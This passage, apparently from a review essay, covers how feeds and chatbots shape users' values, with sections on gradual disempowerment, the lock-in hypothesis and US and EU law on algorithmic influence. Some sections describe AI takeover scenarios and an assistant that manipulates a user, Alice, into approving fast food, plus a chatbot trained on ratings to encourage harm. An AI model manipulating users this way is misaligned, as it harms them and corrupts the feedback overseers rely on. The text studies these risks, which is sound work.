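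An agreement to leave TikTok together might not last. Even after the others had received an offer to leave, the average user still wanted $39 to stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students might enjoy being among the few on campus with access. If so, students might all prefer a campus without TikTok but still be tempted to go back, and only a rule that applied to everyone would solve the problem.

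Companies can also make the trap worse on purpose. The most common reason people gave for still using the platforms was fear of missing out, and a company can increase this fear without improving its product. Apple's iPhones, for example, use green bubbles to mark text conversations with people who have other phones, and the stigma attached to the green bubbles gives people a reason to buy an iPhone. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026) argues for regulating features that mainly penalize people who stay away. A user's own choice may therefore explain little about why she is on a platform if its designers chose to make staying off it unpleasant.

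### Losing influence without deciding to

In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, without anyone deciding to give it up, which they call "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts such scenarios with the older fear that AI systems will suddenly seize control.

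Kulveit and colleagues describe one way AI could weaken citizens' influence over the state. Governments have reason to listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work. Each ministry or company that replaces staff with AI saves money, and each replacement may be sensible by itself. But a government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them. It could also use AI to influence public opinion, which would make it harder for citizens to organize resistance. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent this, and that the loss of influence could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction.

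*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, objects that handing decisions to AI need not mean losing control. Human decision-makers can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AI that shared people's goals might carry out their wishes better. This is plausible if people can still take back the power to decide. A client who cannot dismiss her lawyer, for example, can only hope that the lawyer will keep serving her.

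The same reply argues that a gradual loss gives people time to understand the problem better and use AI to help solve it, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no second chance. But this assumes that people will notice the loss while they can still reverse it. The participants in Green and Chen's loan experiment did not notice that they had become more cautious, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to become less able to resist as the process continues.

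Corporations and bureaucracies have always needed people to run them, which gave their staff some power to refuse. If AI removes that need, the problem would differ from the loss of influence to these institutions that citizens have long complained about. Whether it will depends on how far AI progresses, and *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress. The experiments on feeds, risk scores and chatbots cannot settle the matter, because they measured people's opinions and judgements over minutes or months, not how much governments depend on their citizens.

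If Kulveit and colleagues are right, every step towards disempowerment results from a human choice, but no one chooses the outcome. The same was true of the job advertisement that reached fewer women than men. The network could have changed its auction, but no single organization could reverse a change across a whole economy.

### Software and users that change each other

Competition limits what people can achieve by choosing differently. Their choices may also explain less of the change in their values and thought, because AI systems have already influenced those choices. Pedreschi and colleagues use the term "human–AI coevolution" for the continuous influence of people and algorithms on each other. If Ana chooses angry political posts in March, the feed she had in February may be part of the reason.

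People have always influenced each other's tastes, and a librarian's suggestion can change what someone reads for years. Pedreschi and colleagues think recommender systems differ from such influences in degree. These systems run on nearly every online platform, tailor suggestions to each person, and record both the suggestion and the response. Companies can retrain them quickly with little human oversight, and the number of people and items involved makes the results hard to predict.

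A simulation of police patrols by Ensign and colleagues, described by Pedreschi and colleagues, shows how such a process can go wrong. Each day the software sends officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol, which adds to the crime recorded in those districts, so the software sends still more officers there. The predictions end up far from the historical pattern of crime. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that makes officers less likely to return to a district as the crimes they discover there enter the data. A designer's choice can therefore matter a great deal even in a self-reinforcing system.

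Researchers know much less about how this process works on real platforms. They usually have data on what users chose, but not on what the software had recommended or when the company retrained it. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) reports that the long-run effects remain poorly understood, and that it is hard to keep an experiment's treatment and comparison groups from interacting. There is good evidence that people and recommender systems influence each other, but nobody can yet say how much of Ana's taste after five years would be due to her feed.

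### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that if a whole population consults the same chatbot, it could settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly change, a state they call "lock-in". In their account, the chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them. Users mistake its answers for independent confirmation and become more confident, and the chatbot then learns from their increased confidence.

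In their mathematical model, n people and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage by which a congestion charge would cut traffic. Everyone receives a new, imperfect measurement in each round. The chatbot combines its own information with the users' estimates, giving each user's stated confidence a weight of λ₁. Users combine their own measurements with the chatbot's estimate, giving its confidence a weight of λ₂. (Confidence here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate.) Lock-in occurs if

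n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.2. If the chatbot's confidence rises by 1 unit, each user's confidence rises by 0.2 units. The chatbot then learns from all 100 users, and its confidence rises by another 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 units. The original increase has come back four times as large, although nobody has learned anything new. As this repeats, the early measurements keep gaining weight, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate and cannot outweigh them. If both weights were 0.05, only 0.25 units would come back, and the group would eventually reach the right answer.

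With a million users, even tiny weights would meet the condition, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also name forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that chatbots acquire independently of humans, and leave open how these would interact with the feedback. In the theorem, "false" means only that the estimate will not settle exactly on the truth. If the early measurements of 100 people happen to average close to the right number, the group may end up overconfident but nearly correct.

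The researchers also simulated discussions of four topics from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. A small OpenAI model played all 100 participants and the authority they consulted. In every simulation, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. This is weak evidence about people, because they do not all share one model's leanings and can learn things from outside the conversation.

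Evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They then checked whether the trend turned downwards when a new version of a model replaced an old one, assuming that the new version had learned from newer human data. On their main measure, it did after all three updates they could study. For one update, however, only two of their six measures showed a statistically significant downturn. When they followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other differences, all six measures again pointed towards less variety, but only two of these results were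 statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues found that users' messages sometimes became less varied after a chatbot update, but their results do not show that anyone's beliefs became false or harder to change. An update can change what people write without changing what they believe. If a new version is better at essays, for example, more students may use it for the same few homework questions. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why variety fell, and call for experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots.

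### What a user's approval can show

A company may not be able to answer criticism just by pointing out that its users are satisfied. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives an example. Alice has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat better, telling it to refuse any later requests for fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximize her eventual satisfaction, it might learn that calming her worries about her health works better than reminding her of her diet. Alice would then end up eating fast food and be sincerely happy with the assistant.

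If an AI assistant changes a user and also leads her to approve of the change, her approval is weak evidence that the change was good for her, because the assistant would have produced that approval either way. Suppose that 90% of users approve of changes that are good for them, and 30% approve of changes that are bad. If good and bad changes are equally common, a user's approval raises the chance that the change was good from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.30) = 75%. Now suppose the assistant also makes people content with bad changes, so that 85% approve of those. Approval then raises the chance only to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.85), or about 51%.

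Something like this may already happen on a small scale. In the experiments with biased autocomplete, most people called the suggestions balanced even though their opinions had shifted. Continued use is also weak evidence of consent, since many of the students who used TikTok wished it did not exist. A company could learn more by asking people beforehand what changes they would welcome, or by asking similar people who had used a different system.

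But approval that results from influence is not always suspect. Someone who learns to love the piano usually does so because of a teacher, and nobody thinks less of her enthusiasm for that. So the objection to Alice's assistant must be about more than the fact that it changed her.

### Which changes in values are objectionable

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that whether a change in a person's values is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are better. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that jazz is worth appreciating, goes to concerts for weeks and gradually learns to enjoy it. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but most people would object only to what the cult did.

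Ammann suggests that the main difference is how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. In a third case, a person comes to love jazz through videos that a recommender system keeps showing them. Ammann considers this case ambiguous because nobody forced the viewer to watch, but the viewer did not set out to change and the company selected the videos partly for profit.

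X's algorithm does rather badly on Ammann's test. After it was switched off, people still followed the activists it had led them to, and they can hardly correct a change they haven't noticed. The test also counts against software that prevents legitimate change, such as a feed tied to a user's original interests.

Ammann acknowledges that the test has limits. Few children choose their upbringing, but we do not usually call the values they learn from it illegitimate. The test may also rule out changes that people would later be glad of, if those changes work only when people cannot back out halfway.

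Values can also change because technology creates problems that the old ones do not cover. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, draw on the philosopher John Dewey to describe values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and share to some extent with their society. This differs from Schwartz's definition, which concerns the goals that guide one person. When a new situation makes people uneasy in a way their existing values do not explain, they have to think again, and the result may be one of three kinds of change:

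- In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value for one situation only. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made people uncomfortable even when it was not recording, so they applied a wider idea of privacy to it. Their general understanding of privacy stayed the same.
- In value adaptation, the new interpretation spreads to other situations. People came to doubt that the internet should remember everything after old photographs had cost some of them their jobs, and court cases around 2014 helped establish a "right to be forgotten".
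- In value emergence, people develop a value that had no real predecessor, as happened with sustainability from the 1980s.

In a summary of the paper, van de Poel (2022) adds the example of explainability, the idea that people should be able to find out why an AI system reached its result. Explainability became a value when machine learning produced systems that nobody could easily interpret. AI caused this change in the sense that the problem would not have arisen without it. But people recognized the problem and worked out a response, which is very different from a feed changing their opinions without their noticing.

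A value that arose in response to technology is not necessarily a good one. Van de Poel and Kudina mention glass office doors, which lead people to expect openness at work but also lead employees to accept being watched. *Understanding value change* therefore treats explaining a change in values and justifying it as largely separate questions. A historian could explain why employees came to care less about privacy and still leave open whether they should have.

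### Earlier or later preferences

We need a standard to justify a change in someone's preferences, but her preferences before and after the change give conflicting answers. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* notes that the usual rules for making decisions do not immediately help with choices such as whether to adopt a child. Becoming a parent may change what someone cares about most, whereas carrying an umbrella will not change how much she minds getting wet.

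*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* studies this problem with the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them, and rates each round with them at −100. After the first round he becomes a believer and rates each such round at +100. Suppose there are ten rounds and a round without conspiracy theories is worth 0. The total depends on whether we use Bob's ratings from before or after he became a believer.

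| Preferences used to judge | Ten rounds of conspiracy theories | Ten rounds without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's in each round | −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = +1,000 | 0 |

Bob would have objected beforehand to what the system did, and he approves of it afterwards. Most of us would side with the earlier Bob. But suppose the system had instead shown him difficult music, which he hated at first and then came to love. The ratings could be the same, yet many people would side with the later Bob. We cannot decide from the ratings alone which preferences to use. Ammann's test can distinguish the two cases if Bob asked for help learning to enjoy the music and could have stopped at any time, whereas the system made him a conspiracy theorist against his wishes.

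Always relying on earlier preferences would not solve the problem either. The same paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into a life he came to dislike and keep him there because his original self had wanted it.

The paper compares eight objectives for an AI system whose users' preferences can change, and finds a flaw in each. The most cautious allows the system to act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, under every set of preferences they might come to have. This would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories, since his original preferences count against them. But it would also deny him the music, and in many situations it would prevent the system from acting at all.

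Developers cannot avoid choosing among these standards. According to the paper, training a recommender by reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement amounts to judging each round by the user's preferences at that moment, as in the middle row of Bob's table. Training a chatbot on ratings people give after reading its replies is closer to the bottom row. Companies that use these methods have already decided which of a user's preferences count, whether or not anyone there realized it.

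## How the law assigns responsibility for algorithmic influence

Courts have had to decide whether a recommendation counts as the company's own act. In the United States, the answer affects whether users can sue a company over its feed and how far a state can regulate that feed. European legislators have mostly avoided the question by giving companies duties that apply regardless of who wrote the posts.

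### Section 230 and *Anderson v. TikTok*

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. If a stranger libels Ana on Facebook, she can sue the stranger but usually not Meta. The statute does not mention feeds ranked by algorithm, so when a platform recommends a stranger's video to Ana, a court could treat the recommendation as publishing someone else's information or as the platform's own conduct.

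Federal appeals courts long favoured the first reading. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that arranging and displaying other people's posts by algorithm did not make Facebook responsible for creating them.

The Third Circuit disagreed in August 2024. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, had died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. According to her mother's complaint, TikTok's algorithm put the video on Nylah's "For You" page, although the company knew such videos were spreading and children had died. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, Judge Shwartz (2024) reasoned that the Supreme Court had just treated a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression. If the feed is TikTok's own expression, it is not information "provided by another", so Section 230 does not protect it.

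The ruling is narrow. It might not have applied if Nylah had searched for the video, and it let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether TikTok was at fault. The reasoning is also open to challenge. A newspaper editor who chooses which readers' letters to print also expresses a judgement, but choosing other people's words is ordinary publishing, which Section 230 was meant to protect. The law professor Eric Goldman (2024) rejects the decision outright in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, by McBrien (2024), a lawyer at the privacy organization EPIC, supports the result but not the court's reasoning.

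### *Moody v. NetChoice* and Justice Barrett's doubt

Shwartz relied on the Supreme Court's decision of 1 July 2024 in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how platforms remove and rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but explained that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a feed that reflects a platform's editorial judgements. In a footnote quoted by JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the Court did not decide whether this protection also covers algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" and ignore any independent standards for content.

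Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, explored that gap in a separate opinion. In a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, she wrote that the First Amendment protects people at a company who decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when the owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model determines what is hateful. The Nation (2024) praised the opinion for raising such questions without trying to settle them.

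A company's free-speech claim is stronger the more closely people direct what its algorithm shows. Companies therefore have a reason to stress human choice when they challenge a regulation and to play it down when a user sues. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed against a California law on children's feeds, attributes the feeds to "individual employees" and to algorithms that employees design. When a young woman sued Meta over Instagram, the company blamed content posted by others. The two positions are compatible, since Meta can select posts that other people wrote, but together they would leave the company with a right to select posts and little liability for the effects.

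A feed ranked by engagement falls between Barrett's examples. Someone at the company decided that a share should count as much as five clicks, but nobody decided that Ana should see an angry opinion piece about the congestion charge. Some lower courts have used the footnote in *Moody* to let cases against Meta and TikTok continue. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to block the California law, SB 976, while the companies challenge it. SB 976 bars personalized feeds for children without a parent's consent and limits their use to an hour a day by default. *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (Masnick, 2026) criticizes the court for protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one.

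### What the jury had to decide in the K.G.M. trial

Thousands of other plaintiffs have tried to avoid the dispute about recommendations by suing over the platforms' design. A 20-year-old Californian identified as K.G.M. brought the first of these cases to reach a verdict. She said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child.

Meta asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to dismiss the case before trial. It argued that infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user moves down the page, had only led K.G.M. to other people's content. In *P.F. v. Meta Platforms* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025), Kuhl accepted that users' posts might have contributed to the harm, but held that Meta could still be liable for harm from the feature itself. Section 230 does not protect a company merely because the harm would not have happened without someone else's post.

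As with Ana's feed, the effect had more than one necessary cause. An endless page of dull posts would probably not hold anyone's attention for hours, and neither would a single screen of gripping ones. If pointing to another necessary cause were enough to shift the blame, Meta and the people who wrote the posts could each blame the other.

K.G.M. could not bring a product liability claim to the jury because, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court held that social media platforms are not products. She had to prove negligence instead. Calvert (2026) reports in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* that the jury was also instructed that it could not hold a company liable for hosting or recommending third-party content. She could win only if features or activities in the platforms' design or operation had harmed her.

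The questions in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) show what this required. For each company, jurors answered whether:

1. it was negligent in designing or operating its platform;
2. that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.;
3. it knew, or should have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way;
4. it knew, or should have known, that users would not realize the danger;
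5. it failed to give an adequate warning;
6. a reasonable company would have given one;
7. the failure to warn was a substantial factor in harming her.

None of these questions requires the company to have intended harm. They cover cause and responsibility, two of the three senses in which an effect can be due to human choice. "Should have known" also covers dangers the company never considered.

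On 25 March 2026 the jury found against both companies. The vote on negligence was 10 to 2, Daily Journal reported. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from Google, which owns YouTube. Jurors also found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" and added $3 million in punitive damages. Under California law, malice can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety, so this finding does not establish that anyone intended to hurt her.

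The 70/30 split divides responsibility only between Meta and YouTube, so it does not measure how much each company's software contributed to her condition. The form listed only those two companies and required their shares to add up to 100%, so jurors could not assign a share to TikTok or Snap, which had settled before the trial, or to anything else in her life. She had been exposed to domestic abuse as a young child, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board, quoted by Calvert, cited this as a reason to doubt that the platforms caused her problems.

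Calvert also quotes the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who objects that all media try to keep their audience, as novels do with cliffhangers. But novels end, and a novelist cannot watch each reader and change the next chapter in response. The objection is stronger against the court's distinction between design and content. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns that future plaintiffs could use the verdict to get around Section 230. If a lawyer can call ranking a design feature, Section 230 would protect very little of what a platform does.

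### Appeals and settlements

Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports her view that Section 230 does not address design choices. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Meta's appeal was still pending in early November, so the verdict may not stand.

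Higher courts have been slow to resolve the underlying question. In August the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 similar suits continue without deciding whether Section 230 bars them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The same month, Meta asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that allowed the state's attorney general to pursue claims about addictive design.

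Meanwhile, companies have been settling lawsuits. On 26 August, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the company admitted no wrongdoing. Meta also agreed to make changes to its platforms for young users, including a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications during school hours, and limits on "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

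The next test case in Los Angeles was due to begin in November, but Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with the two teenage plaintiffs that week. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), several law professors say that settlements set no precedent and provide no evidence of how juries would decide. A settlement can still change a platform faster than a verdict would, since the jury in K.G.M.'s case could award her money but did not change Instagram's design.

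### The European Union's rules on feeds

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which the European Union adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why. Users do not have to prove an injury first. Ana's platform would have to tell her that shares have a large influence on her feed, but not necessarily that one share counts as five clicks.

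Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling, which is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. This version need not be the default. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning users to a profiled feed after they had chosen another one. Such a choice may have a limited effect. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the political views of people who had been using it.

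Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring the largest platforms to assess each year the serious risks from their design, including their recommender systems, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, and people's physical and mental well-being. A company can therefore breach the Act by failing to look for harmful effects that nobody intended. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

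Early enforcement focused on other duties. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The Commission has also been investigating X's recommender system, and in January 2026 it widened the inquiry to cover X's switch to ranking by Grok. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. The Commission could treat the recommendation of content as part of the design, which the jury in Los Angeles could not do.

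### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans manipulative AI systems that meet four conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken. The decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

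The words "or the effect" mean that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the distortion, and under the Act's preamble nobody has to have intended the harm either. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the Commission's February 2025 guidelines apply the ban even to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone meaning them to. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned from simulated users' ratings to encourage harmful behaviour, could plausibly be covered if a company released it to real people. The preamble makes some allowance for distortions caused by outside factors that a provider could not reasonably foresee or control.

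The ban is harder to apply to ordinary sycophancy. A chatbot that persuades Ana she was right in a quarrel may distort her judgement, but one missed apology is hardly significant harm.

American law may instead hold chatbot companies responsible under the design theory. An expert interviewed by American University (2026) expects this theory to work better against them than against social media companies, because a chatbot writes its own replies and the company has no third-party content to blame.

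### Changed beliefs as a legal harm

The rules attach to different decisions, and most of them protect health or safety.

| Rule | Decisions it attaches to | Harm it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| *Anderson v. TikTok* | Objective and training, which determine what the platform promotes | Injuries that state law already recognizes, here a death |
| K.G.M. verdict | Default settings such as autoplay, and the lack of a warning | Mental illness and self-harm |
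| Meta's settlement with the states | Default settings, and young people's use | Addiction and mental health |
| California's SB 976 | Task (whether software personalizes a child's feed) and default settings | Addiction in children |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Objective, which the platform must explain | None required |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Default settings and use, through an alternative feed | None required |
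| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Objective, training and default settings | Rights, civic discourse, elections, health |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Any decision that produces a manipulative system | Significant harm, chiefly to health or finances |

K.G.M.'s injuries included body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people are preoccupied with imagined or slight flaws in their appearance. The disorder involves a distorted belief, but the court could compensate her for it because it is also an illness. Someone whose feed had made her more hostile to the other political party would have no comparable injury to claim, and American courts would be reluctant to recognize one because the First Amendment protects political persuasion.

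Proof would be another obstacle. In the experiment on X, 25.2% of people who switched to the algorithm called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of people without it. If the algorithm led nobody to drop that view, it caused the view in (25.2 − 19.6) ÷ 25.2, or about 22%, of the people who held it after switching. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that her account is more likely true than not, so with only these figures, every one of those people would lose, even though the algorithm had changed some of their minds.

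Consumer protection law avoids this difficulty by focusing on what a company tells the public. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Facebook had deceived users about privacy, but the state failed to prove that the company had made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19 (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). Even if the state had proved this, Facebook would have been liable for its false statements about moderation, not for any false beliefs users picked up from the posts.

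The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering changed beliefs because it addresses risks to "civic discourse", which regulators can assess across a whole society using averages. An experiment like the one on X could be evidence of such a risk even though it cannot identify any person whose beliefs the feed changed. But the Act does not define how much influence on opinion is too much, and a regulator who tried to define it would soon be judging which opinions people should hold.

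None of these rules treats a change in someone's values as a harm in itself. Like Ammann's test, the AI Act's condition about informed decisions concerns how a change came about, but under the Act this matters only if a harmful decision follows. The ban would not cover a system that secretly made Ana care less about the natural world but led her to no decision that significantly harmed anyone.
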